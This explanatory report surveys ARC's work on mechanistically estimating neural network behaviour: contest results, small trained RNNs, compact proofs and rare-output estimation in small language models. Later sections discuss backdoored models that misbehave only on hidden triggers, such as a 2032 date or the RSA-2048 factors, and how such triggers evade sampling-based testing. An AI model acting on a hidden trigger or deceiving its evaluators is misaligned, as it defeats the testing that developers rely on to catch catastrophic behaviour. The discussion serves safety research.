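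Doubling the width should therefore increase the crossover depth by a factor of about 1.4. That would take it from 24 at width 128 to 34, 48 and 68 at the next three widths, which is consistent with the table. But the depths tested were too far apart to establish the exact rule.

### Early evidence from Phase 2

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, which brought the depth-to-width ratio back to 1/64. AIcrowd says they did this to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. A win for such methods in Phase 2 would show that outsiders can reproduce and extend ARC's advantage on networks that suit the method, but it would not reverse the result on the deeper Phase 1 networks.

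Phase 2 is still harder than ARC's original test in one respect, because the factorized third-order algorithm needs far more compute on the Phase 2 networks. It takes about as much compute as 15nL runs of the network, which is about 15,000 runs for Wu and colleagues' 4-layer networks and about 246,000 for the Phase 2 networks. The Phase 2 figure is 3.7 times the contest budget, so entrants had to cut the algorithm's compute substantially before they could use it.

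One of them published a detailed account in September. 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, describes a program that never runs the network on sampled inputs. LLMs wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction. It developed in three main steps:

- Rearranging the third-order calculation reduced the compute to half the budget without changing the answer. The squared error was 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.
- Approximating part of the fourth-order information as a multiple of the covariances, with one number per layer, cut the error to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. 504aldo doesn't know why this approximation works so well.
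- Compressing what the program keeps from earlier layers, and using a faster way to multiply matrices, reduced the compute to a quarter of the budget with little change in the error.

The program's public score was 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, which put it tenth out of 139 on 10 September. Plain sampling scores about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on these networks, so the program did about 220 times better. Its error was about 56 times lower than that of sampling with the whole budget, and it used only a quarter of the budget, which accounts for the remaining factor of four.

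504aldo compared the program with plain sampling, but the point sets from Phase 1 would be a stronger baseline. Even if they improved on plain sampling by a factor of seven again, they would still trail the program by a factor of about 30. ARC's example program, which tracks only means and covariances, also beat plain sampling, by a factor of about three.

These results allow a rough check of the theory. By Team Puffi's figures, ARC's third-order method was about 18 times behind full-budget sampling in Phase 1, while 504aldo's first third-order program was about 27 times ahead of it in Phase 2. Third-order methods therefore improved about 500-fold relative to sampling, close to the 512-fold improvement suggested by the conjecture. Using kwon's Phase 1 figure instead would make the improvement about 3,500-fold. The comparison combines separate implementations and sets of networks, so the close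 match may be partly luck, but the direction and rough size of the change support the theory.

The hybrids also became less useful. 504aldo estimated that combining the program with sampling would be worthwhile only if a correction reduced the sampling variance by a factor of at least 33, and the best available correction reduced it by a factor of 1.5. A simpler hybrid, described in *Complementary errors beat either branch*, gave 75% of the weight to a covariance-based estimate and 25% to a sampled one. This reduced the score by 25%, to 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, which was still more than 50 times worse than 504aldo's.

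504aldo's program isn't purely mechanistic, because it uses some constants fitted to eight public networks. The leading entries on the leaderboard had slightly lower errors than 504aldo's and used only about 15% of the budget. 504aldo could not work out how the leading teams did this, so nobody outside those teams can say whether their methods are mechanistic.

Phase 2 is due to close on 17 October 2026, and a participant wrote on the contest forum that the winners will be announced on 15 November. In its most recent update on Phase 1, AIcrowd said the rerun on private networks was still in progress. ARC had not published its own analysis of either round by early October.

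In Phase 1, no published mechanistic entry matched plain sampling on networks 256 wide and 32 deep. This matters even if cumulant propagation wins Phase 2, because the matching sampling principle covers deep, narrow networks as well as wide, shallow ones. A few months of failed attempts don't prove that no mechanistic method can match sampling on these networks, and ednacob's unexplained entry might be one that does.

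## How far does the work reach into trained networks?

ARC reports estimating the accuracy of some trained networks about as efficiently as sampling does, but the largest of these has 32 parameters. It has closely studied a 432-parameter network but has no estimate for it that is competitive with sampling. ARC also has a partly finished method for networks in which training sets only the last layer.

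### Why training breaks the random-network method

Cumulant propagation drops high-order cumulants, which are small in wide random networks, but the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that some of them can become important after training.

A small example shows how. Suppose three neurons each output 1 or −1. Two of them are independent coin flips, h₁ and h₂, and the remaining one is their product, h₃ = h₁h₂. Any two of the three are independent, so every mean and covariance is the same as for three unrelated coin flips. Now let a later neuron compute

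ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2),

which equals 1 when all three are 1 and zero otherwise. If h₁ and h₂ are both 1, so is h₃, so this happens a quarter of the time and the true average is 0.25. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives 0.107. Correcting for the third cumulant raises the estimate to 0.185, which is better but still well short.

The connection can also appear only in cumulants of much higher order. If one neuron is the product of nine independent ones, any nine of the ten are independent, and no joint cumulant of fewer than ten different neurons reveals the connection. A layer of 256 neurons has about 10²⁴ tenth-order cumulants, far too many to compute. But naming the ten relevant neurons takes only 80 bits, so a short piece of advice could solve the problem. Training could produce such a pattern if the pattern lowered the loss, though random weights almost never would.

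### Training only the second layer

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first serious attempt at a trained case used a network with a very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights and trained second-layer weights. ARC's goal, set in 2025, was an estimator that matches sampling for every choice of second-layer weights, including the worst one, on average over the random first layer. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the worst choice of weights could make the high-order cumulants the largest.

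The new method uses f(x), the total that enters the output neuron. The estimator can calculate the average output from the cumulants of f. A polynomial in the inputs approximates f well, and the advice consists of its Hermite coefficients: a vector b for degree 1, a matrix C for degree 2, a three-way table for degree 3, and so on.

To see how the tables give the cumulants, suppose f has only the first two:

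f(x) = b·x + ½(xᵀCx − tr C),

where tr C is the sum of the diagonal entries of C. Then

variance = b·b + ½ tr(C²), and third cumulant = 3bᵀCb + tr(C³).

Each term multiplies copies of the tables together and sums the products over shared indices, a calculation called a tensor network. When f has tables of every degree, each cumulant is a sum of infinitely many tensor networks.

The advice can be about as long as the list of second-layer weights. With 10 inputs and a million hidden neurons, it can hold every table up to about degree 6. According to ARC, the advice has enough room as long as the estimator is competing with fewer samples than there are hidden neurons. ARC also believes an algorithm could learn the tables alongside training. This is plausible because the first layer never changes, so f depends linearly on the trained weights and each gradient step adds a correction to each table.

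ARC had not finished its method for approximating the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, the estimator can approximate the sum by brute force in the time allowed. Otherwise it needs a faster way to evaluate tensor networks and identify those too small to matter. ARC had made what it called substantial partial progress on this, but it reported no experiments and was unsure whether the finished algorithm would beat sampling in practice.

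Even a complete solution would leave out much of what makes trained networks hard to analyze, because training with a fixed first layer can only recombine random features of the input, not create new ones.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a public collection of small networks whose weights all come from training. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform four kinds of simple task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

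These are recurrent neural networks, or RNNs, which read a list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The network keeps a small set of hidden neurons, h, which start at zero. When it reads the number x, it updates them by

new h = ReLU(Ah + Bx),

where A and B are tables of weights. After the last number, another table of weights turns h into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. ARC measures accuracy on lists of independent Gaussian numbers.

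| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

### The 10-parameter network

In a list of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC used its analysis of the trained network to make a version by hand that is always right. After reading x₀, its two neurons contain ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After reading x₁, they contain ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so the first neuron is active if x₁ is larger and the second if x₀ is larger. The network then picks the position of the smaller number. For the list 3, 5, the neurons' values go from (3, 0) to (2, 0), and the network picks the position of the 3.

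The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. Because it uses ReLU and has no biases, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the two scores is

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

with a₀ and a₁ both positive. There are six wedges to check. In four of them, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer should switch from one position to the other. In these wedges a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048, so the switch happens slightly off the line.

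If the coefficients differ by a small fraction δ, the switch is about δ/2 radians from where it should be. This creates a thin sliver of wrong answers on each side of the origin, and together they take up

δ/(2π) = 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000

of all inputs. The measured error rate is very close to this. The estimate takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

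### Surprise accounting

An accurate estimate can still miss part of the explanation. To decide whether it fully understands a network, ARC uses a measure called surprise accounting, which it introduced in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The measure is a total in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The surprise of the explanation measures the coincidences that the explanation includes but doesn't account for. The surprise given the explanation measures how much remains unlikely once the explanation is taken into account.

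ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This observation has one bit of surprise because the gate could have been an AND, and the total falls to

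1 + 256 log₂(4/3) ≈ 107 bits.

The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so for any input, one of the two halves is TRUE. Checking this takes 23 yes-or-no observations and leaves no remaining surprise, so the total is 23 bits. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying its negation, so there was no further pattern to find.

For the 10-parameter network, ARC counts:

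- 10 bits for the signs of the weights
- 4 bits for whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each because 2¹¹ is 2,048

The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. It thinks the two plausibly match here, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal to reach such a low error rate, but it did not measure the selection directly. The total also depends on which alternatives one considers. In the circuit, for example, the last gate would have been more surprising if it could have been any of ten kinds of gate.

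### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region one by one works only for very shallow networks. In the 432-parameter network, 16 neurons can each be on or off at each of 10 steps, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, though most can never occur. An explanation that listed the regions would contain far more bits of surprise than the weights, and working through it would take far longer than sampling.

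For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the number of checks by finding approximate symmetries, which let it treat several regions as the same. Its two estimates, which used different amounts of compute, roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. Its analysis also led to a handmade version with 99.99% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

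With 432 parameters there were too many regions even for this approach, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable job. It found that neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. When the network reads x, they update approximately as follows:

new h₂ = h₂ + h₄, and new h₄ = ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄).

If h₂ + h₄ is the old maximum, neuron 2 takes that value and neuron 4 takes the amount by which x exceeds it, or 0 if x is not larger. Their sum is then the new maximum. For the list 3, 5, 4, the pair (h₂, h₄) goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0).

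Neurons 1, 6 and 7 use this pair. Neuron 7 compares the latest number with the maximum so far. Neurons 1 and 6 do the same but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. Leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum, so these comparisons help with the task. ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten maximums with one number left out, and it was 99% accurate. But it needed 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must combine these quantities more compactly.

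ARC could describe only 5 of the 16 neurons this way. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its handmade network. The descriptions it found are also approximate, and it had no way to calculate how their errors affect the answer.

These errors matter because the trained network is wrong 4.7% of the time. Describing neuron 6 as "approximately" some maximum helps explain how the network can be right, but not which small deviations change its answer or how often they do. As an estimate of the trained network's accuracy, the handmade network's 99% would be off by 3.7 percentage points. Running the trained network on about 33 random inputs would typically give an equally good estimate.

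### The public challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to mechanistically estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same compute. ARC says it would consider success a major research breakthrough.

The challenge is hard partly because sampling such a small network takes so little compute. One run takes about 6,000 FLOPs, so a thousand runs take about 6 million and give an estimate with a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method with the same budget would have to be at least that accurate.

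An estimate for one network could also be close by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, repeating this many times, and averaging the estimate's squared error over the noisy networks. Retraining the network from different random seeds would be a better test but would take more compute. ARC provides five other networks with the same architecture, and a good method should work on those too.

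Martin Keane worked on what appears to be this network and posted his notes on LessWrong. He found that the calculation is linear once you know which neurons are on at each step, and that this pattern depends on the order of the two largest numbers and the distance between them. He said there was more he did not understand and was not sure he had followed the brief.

One of Keane's experiments helps show why the problem is difficult. When he set all but the two largest inputs to zero, the network was right every time. Its usual errors therefore seem to depend on the smaller inputs, so an accuracy estimate would have to account for them. No solution to the challenge appears to have been published by early October 2026.

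ARC expects that a solution would need to combine descriptions of neurons with the symmetry-based counting it used on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would need to do most of the analysis. It calls its own analysis by hand a warm-up.

### Advice as compression

Such an algorithm would need a standard format for advice. The Alignment Research Center's leading idea is to use a compressed description from which the network can be rebuilt quickly. In the 2025 version, the estimator first checks that the description reproduces the original network.

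The Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, by Mike Winer, uses AlphaZero to show why the speed requirement matters. AlphaZero learned board games without any training data, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce its weights exactly, but only by repeating all of training. Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before.

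A short description also isn't the same as an explanation. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a thousand coin flips, this is about a thousand bits, even though there is nothing to explain. *Sophistication*, a related measure, counts only the bits needed to describe a set of which the string is a typical member. For the coin flips, that set is all strings of the same length, which takes very few bits to describe. For a trained network, the set would be a family of networks with the same learned structure, similar to the structured distribution that ARC hopes advice could describe.

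ARC doubts that the plan works as stated, because compressing the weights would miss structure hidden behind a one-way function. Winer calls many of ARC's ideas about advice "half-baked."

The plan would also need an estimator for random RNNs before it could apply to the RNNs in AlgZoo. ARC does not have one and expects random RNNs to be much harder than random MLPs. An RNN uses the same weights at every step, so interesting structure is more likely to arise by chance.

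### Compact proofs

Another group has analyzed small trained networks to a stricter standard. They write a program that reads a network's weights and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A record of the program running is a proof of that bound, so a faster program gives a shorter, or more compact, proof. Trying every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most compute. If the researchers understand how the network works, they can check fewer cases. This work is not fully independent of ARC, which funded the first paper after Christiano helped start the project.

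In that paper, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks all learned the same method. They give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and then copy whatever receives the most attention. The researchers turned this description into 102 proof strategies, including these:

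| Proof strategy | Average guaranteed accuracy | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵, or about 34 million |
| Use the full description of how the network works | 70.2% | 2²¹, or about 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two parts of the network | 34.9% | 2²¹, or about 2 million |

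Understanding the network therefore reduced the compute about four million times, with only a small loss in the guarantee.

The faster proofs lose so much accuracy because they have to use worst-case bounds for anything the researchers don't understand. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's weight matrices separately, each simplification caused only a small error. But the proof had to cover the case where these errors combine in the most harmful way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. This network had only one layer and no MLP, and a deeper network would have many more errors to combine.

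The next step was to handle an MLP. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a small transformer that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. It found that the transformer's 512 MLP neurons approximate an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles under a curve. This made it possible to bound the MLP's error for all inputs in time proportional to the size of the network. The bounds were between 48% and 70%, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. Bounds below 100% show that this explanation of the MLP has some content, but they were more than ten times too high.

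Compact proofs can also settle disagreements about how a network works. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) drew on both to give a third explanation in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They used it to guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, with a program three times faster than trying every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any explanation of this kind, because a more accurate explanation allows a tighter bound and a simpler one allows a shorter proof.

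The guarantees hold even if the explanation is wrong, because a wrong explanation can only loosen the bound. ARC's estimators rely on the advice they are given, so wrong advice can make their estimates wrong. ARC accepts this risk because a proof about a large network would have to rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including those nobody has reason to expect.

Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, heuristically estimated the accuracy of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. He roughly followed the 34-million-FLOP proof but estimated the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that his estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. His estimates relied on an analysis that people had done by hand, whereas ARC's plan for larger networks requires an algorithm to find the explanation during training.

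## Has any of it been used on language models?

ARC tested an early form of its approach on language models with one to four layers. It estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than plain sampling did, but usually worse than methods that search for inputs that trigger those outputs. Nobody appears to have published a test on a larger model.

### The test

Wu and Hilton used three transformers trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web text and Python code. These models are tiny by current standards but far larger than the 432-parameter network that ARC cannot yet explain. Each model's last table of weights alone, which turns 512 internal numbers into a score for each of 48,262 possible tokens, has about 25 million entries.

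The experiments used a harmless event in place of a catastrophe. The event was the model giving its highest score to one chosen token, such as "tree," and the task was to estimate how often this happened on random inputs. The inputs came from eight distributions, each producing sequences of 21 to 34 tokens. One produced strings of hexadecimal digits, another produced common Spanish tokens, and a third started with "He screamed" or "She screamed" and continued in capital letters. Apart from a few fixed tokens, every token was drawn independently, so the "English" inputs were jumbles of common words.

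To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. With that many runs, plain sampling would estimate the probability as zero about half the time for the most common targets and almost always for the rarest.

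Ordinary squared error would be useless here, because always guessing zero would look nearly perfect. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of p to q, so tenfold errors in the same direction give the same loss at any probability. It penalizes underestimates more, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

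Several methods often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss. So Wu and Hilton replaced each raw estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to fit the known answers for the other tokens. This turns a zero into a small positive number, but nobody would have those answers in a real safety test.

### Searching for the rare output

Importance sampling favors inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for having favored them. Suppose the model outputs "tree" exactly when the first token is a particular one with a one-in-a-million probability. We could make half the inputs we sample start with that token. Each time "tree" appears, we count it as 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶, instead of 1. About half the runs contribute this amount, so after only a handful of runs the average is close to the correct answer, 10⁻⁶.

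The hard part is finding a good distribution. Wu and Hilton's simpler method uses gradients to measure how much each input token raises the target's score, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats each position separately, so it can miss an output that requires a particular combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

Their other method, *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling*, takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring changes that raise the target's score. They adapted its steps from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. This method can find combinations of tokens, which may be why it did better on the larger models.

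### Extrapolating from activations

ARC's preferred approach, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal activations or its scores, and estimates how often that distribution would produce the target output. It can do this without finding any input that triggers that output.

A simple version that fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score barely improved on guessing a constant. According to Hilton, a Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the data did not describe the tails well, and rare outputs depend on the tails.

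The better version is called *quadratic logit decomposition*, or QLD:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final layer's activations each time.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts, a and b. Part a lies along one direction that is important for the target token, and b is everything else.
3. Combine every a with every b, as if the two parts were independent.
4. Return the share of combinations that would make the model choose the target.

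With 65,000 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one, so most of the compute still goes into running the model.

The benefit of recombining the two parts depends on how each contributes. If both are Gaussian and contribute equally, detecting an output with probability p takes about 1/√p inputs. For a one-in-a-billion output, that is about 32,000 inputs instead of a billion. If only one part matters, recombining them doesn't help.

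QLD chooses the parts so that they are uncorrelated, but that doesn't make them independent. For example, if x is Gaussian, x and x² − 1 are uncorrelated, even though x determines x² − 1. When a and b are related like this, many of the combinations may never occur with real inputs.

### Which methods did best

All the methods beat a constant guess on average. Wu and Hilton chose the best possible constant for each distribution to represent plain sampling, which almost never produces these outputs.

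| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | Factor of 14 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | Factor of 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | Factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | Factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | Factor of 5 |

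Wu and Hilton also reported the squared error of the logarithm, which the last column converts into a typical ratio between estimate and truth. Even the best method was usually off by a factor of about five.

QLD was the best method in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model with Spanish tokens. Its loss was 32% below that of a constant guess on the one-layer model but only 18% below on the four-layer model. Metropolis–Hastings improved on the constant guess by 38% on the one-layer model and 44% on the four-layer model. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect QLD to catch up on deeper networks.

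When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved at first but then leveled off, still behind importance sampling. They concluded that the assumption of independence was limiting it. To do better, QLD would need a more accurate account of how the activations depend on one another, which is what ARC means by an explanation.

QLD uses the same 65,000 runs for all 256 targets, while importance sampling needs new runs for each one, an advantage that the losses don't reflect. This would help someone who wanted to monitor many possible outputs, but it would help much less in ARC's main plan, where a single detector determines what counts as a catastrophe.

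### What ARC concluded

Wu and Hilton remained more interested in activation extrapolation, partly because searching for inputs must eventually fail. Suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

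They also want estimates that developers can train against. Training against an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, but an estimate based on activations wouldn't require anyone to find a bad input first.

The experiment doesn't support either of these arguments for pursuing the approach. David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, says in his post *Low Probability Estimation* that the paper "ultimately presents a negative result for our methods."

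It was a limited test of those methods, however. QLD analyzes only the final layer and relies on samples for everything before it, so it would not count as mechanistic by ARC's later standard. Hilton says the methods ARC hopes for would use the intermediate layers much more. Nobody had such a method for a trained transformer in 2024, and ARC still doesn't. Hilton says ARC returned to random networks because trained models have so much structure to find.

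The task was also much easier than a real one. Developers worried about a single token could block it. The behavior they worry about is more likely to involve long responses and actions in the outside world. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model's judgments could be used to define such events. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains a bug. But an estimator would then have to analyze GPT-4 as well.

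### A later attempt on the same models

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same three models and eight distributions but left out the adjustment that relies on known answers, which changed the ranking.

They also introduced a new estimator, which works towards a rare event in stages. It starts with a large set of activations drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's usual ones. It sets a threshold for how close an activation must be to producing the target token, replaces the activations below it with copies of the rest, and changes the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. The final estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each stage. If half survive each time, 30 stages give an estimate of about one in a billion.

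Parulekar and Liu designed a loss to compare the methods' unadjusted estimates. It is large but finite when an estimate is zero, and a setting controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. When the penalties were about equal, the new estimator beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it returned zero. Importance sampling's lead in the original paper therefore depended partly on an adjustment that would be unavailable in practice.

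When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, QLD did better than the new estimator. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it avoids the largest penalties. A developer looking for possible catastrophes might prefer a method that overestimates, although many false alarms would make it hard to use.

The new estimator isn't mechanistic either. It too works only on activations near the end of the network, and it fits a distribution to samples of them. By default, it also treats the activations as independent after rescaling them to be uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu warn that the extreme activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text.

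The reference answers are also uncertain. A one-in-a-billion token appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. That uncertainty is small compared with the spread in the estimators' errors, but it makes results for the rarest tokens less reliable.

### Training small classifiers

ARC's plan also requires training on a mechanistic estimate. In his undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) tested a simple version of this on networks with fewer than 100 parameters. These networks, which are not language models, find the position of the second-largest number in a list, the task that ARC later used in AlgZoo.

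Developers can't directly train a network for accuracy on sampled examples. Each answer is either right or wrong, and a tiny change to the weights almost never changes whether it is right, so the gradient is zero. They normally train on cross-entropy instead, which rewards the network for giving the right answer a high probability. A small network may have to give up some accuracy to do well on cross-entropy.

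An estimate of accuracy over all possible inputs changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a useful gradient. Wu's estimator divides the inputs into regions according to which neurons are on, and approximates each region with a Gaussian. Every neuron can split a region in two, so the estimator keeps only the 10,000 largest regions.

Wu trained networks on cross-entropy until they stopped improving, then continued training them on other measures. For one network that read lists of three numbers, he could calculate the accuracy exactly. Training on that exact accuracy raised it by about 1.6 percentage points, from 83.8% to 85.4%. Training on a smooth substitute for accuracy, computed from samples, raised it by 0.9 points.

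The exact calculation is impractical for longer lists, so Wu used the approximate estimator on 16 networks reading lists of four to eight numbers. The estimator usually improved on cross-entropy, which Wu calls the first compelling case of such estimators beating a traditional machine-learning method. But the sampled substitute, which was designed for the same goal, usually did better than the estimator.

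On one network, the estimates were many percentage points below the true accuracy but rose and fell with it, and training on the estimator worked better than any alternative. So an estimate can be useful for training even when its absolute value is wrong. Nobody has shown that this also holds for rare catastrophes.

Wu designed the estimator for this particular task, and it relies on inputs with a known distribution. To extend it to real data, he suggests using a generative model that turns Gaussian noise into labeled pictures of cats. The estimator would then analyze the generator and the classifier together, which would require understanding both.

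### Larger models

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of ARC's estimators on GPT-2 (whose smallest version has 12 layers) or any larger language model. No frontier developer appears to have said in a paper or a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, that it has used them. In October 2025, Hilton said ARC had not shown that its matching sampling principle holds "in realistic transformer settings." Parulekar and Liu wrote in July 2026 that their results were untested at modern scale.

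Matolcsi says an estimator would eventually have to handle questions such as how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from a dictionary, to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you". The model could reach that ending through a huge number of different stories, and he thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible. He says ARC usually responds that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's own knowledge of the probabilities, but after working on the agenda for a year he still could not explain what this means.

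ARC's other proposed application, mechanistic anomaly detection, has produced even fewer results on language models. In 2025, Wu listed as an open question whether any of these techniques could beat existing methods at detecting anomalies. Matolcsi is more hopeful about this application than about estimating rare outputs. He thinks it could produce techniques that are useful alongside other safety methods, without solving the worst case.

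### Forecasting from samples instead

Developers can estimate some rare behaviors in large models without ARC's theory. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a 2025 paper by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, presents one method for doing so. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method uses a fairly small set of test queries to predict how risk will grow when many more people use the model.

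The method starts with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that any one response to it shows a certain behavior. This probability is tiny for most queries but may be much larger for a few. The method then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the highest probability in a much bigger set of queries.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 100 queries and 10⁻⁵ for the worst of 1,000. If the pattern continued, the probability would reach 10⁻¹ for the worst of 10 million, and the behavior would almost certainly appear in use even though the small test never produced it. Engineers use similar reasoning to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

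The forecast can apply to large models today because it requires no understanding of how they work. But it assumes that the pattern among the worst test queries continues beyond them, and that future queries come from much the same distribution. ARC's ban on generalizing from samples rules out this kind of assumption.

Extrapolating from the worst test queries would fail on Hilton's example of a model that behaves well until it is convinced the year is 2032. If no test query convinces the model of that, those queries contain no information about the trigger. A mechanistic estimator might find the part of the network that checks the year.

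Even a good mechanistic estimator could miss a trigger if it is hard enough to include in the estimator's input distribution. Matolcsi repeats Christiano's old example of an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Testers can't write the factors down, and a random guess would almost never be right. The estimated chance of catastrophe would be so small that training against it would probably have no effect.

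Another sampling method looks for rare responses to a single query. In *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) change a model's activations to make harmful responses more common, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the original model would give them. Parulekar and Liu report that this takes far fewer samples than running the original model. The method uses the model's internals only to find examples faster, so it still depends on the altered model producing the harmful response.

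## What are the main reasons to think it will not scale?

Some of the most detailed criticism of ARC's plan comes from people who worked there. David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he no longer thought its agenda was viable. He gives the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of working, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. He left before the goal of matching sampling reshaped the agenda, but that change addresses only some of his objections.

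### Facts that have no explanation

An explanation of a neural network has to take some facts about its data for granted. Matolcsi calls these facts empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2 will probably continue "Barack" with "Obama" because it has learned that the two words go together. They go together because of American politics, so studying the network's weights couldn't explain why. But if the explanation also took for granted that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to, it would fit a deceptive model as well as an honest one.

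A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better than one that just listed them. But an algorithm rewarded for finding such connections could use all its compute rediscovering physics that the model never learned, and never get to the part of the model that plans to deceive. While Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to design a scoring rule that would direct the algorithm to the right facts. He thought this was crucial and that nobody knew how to do it.

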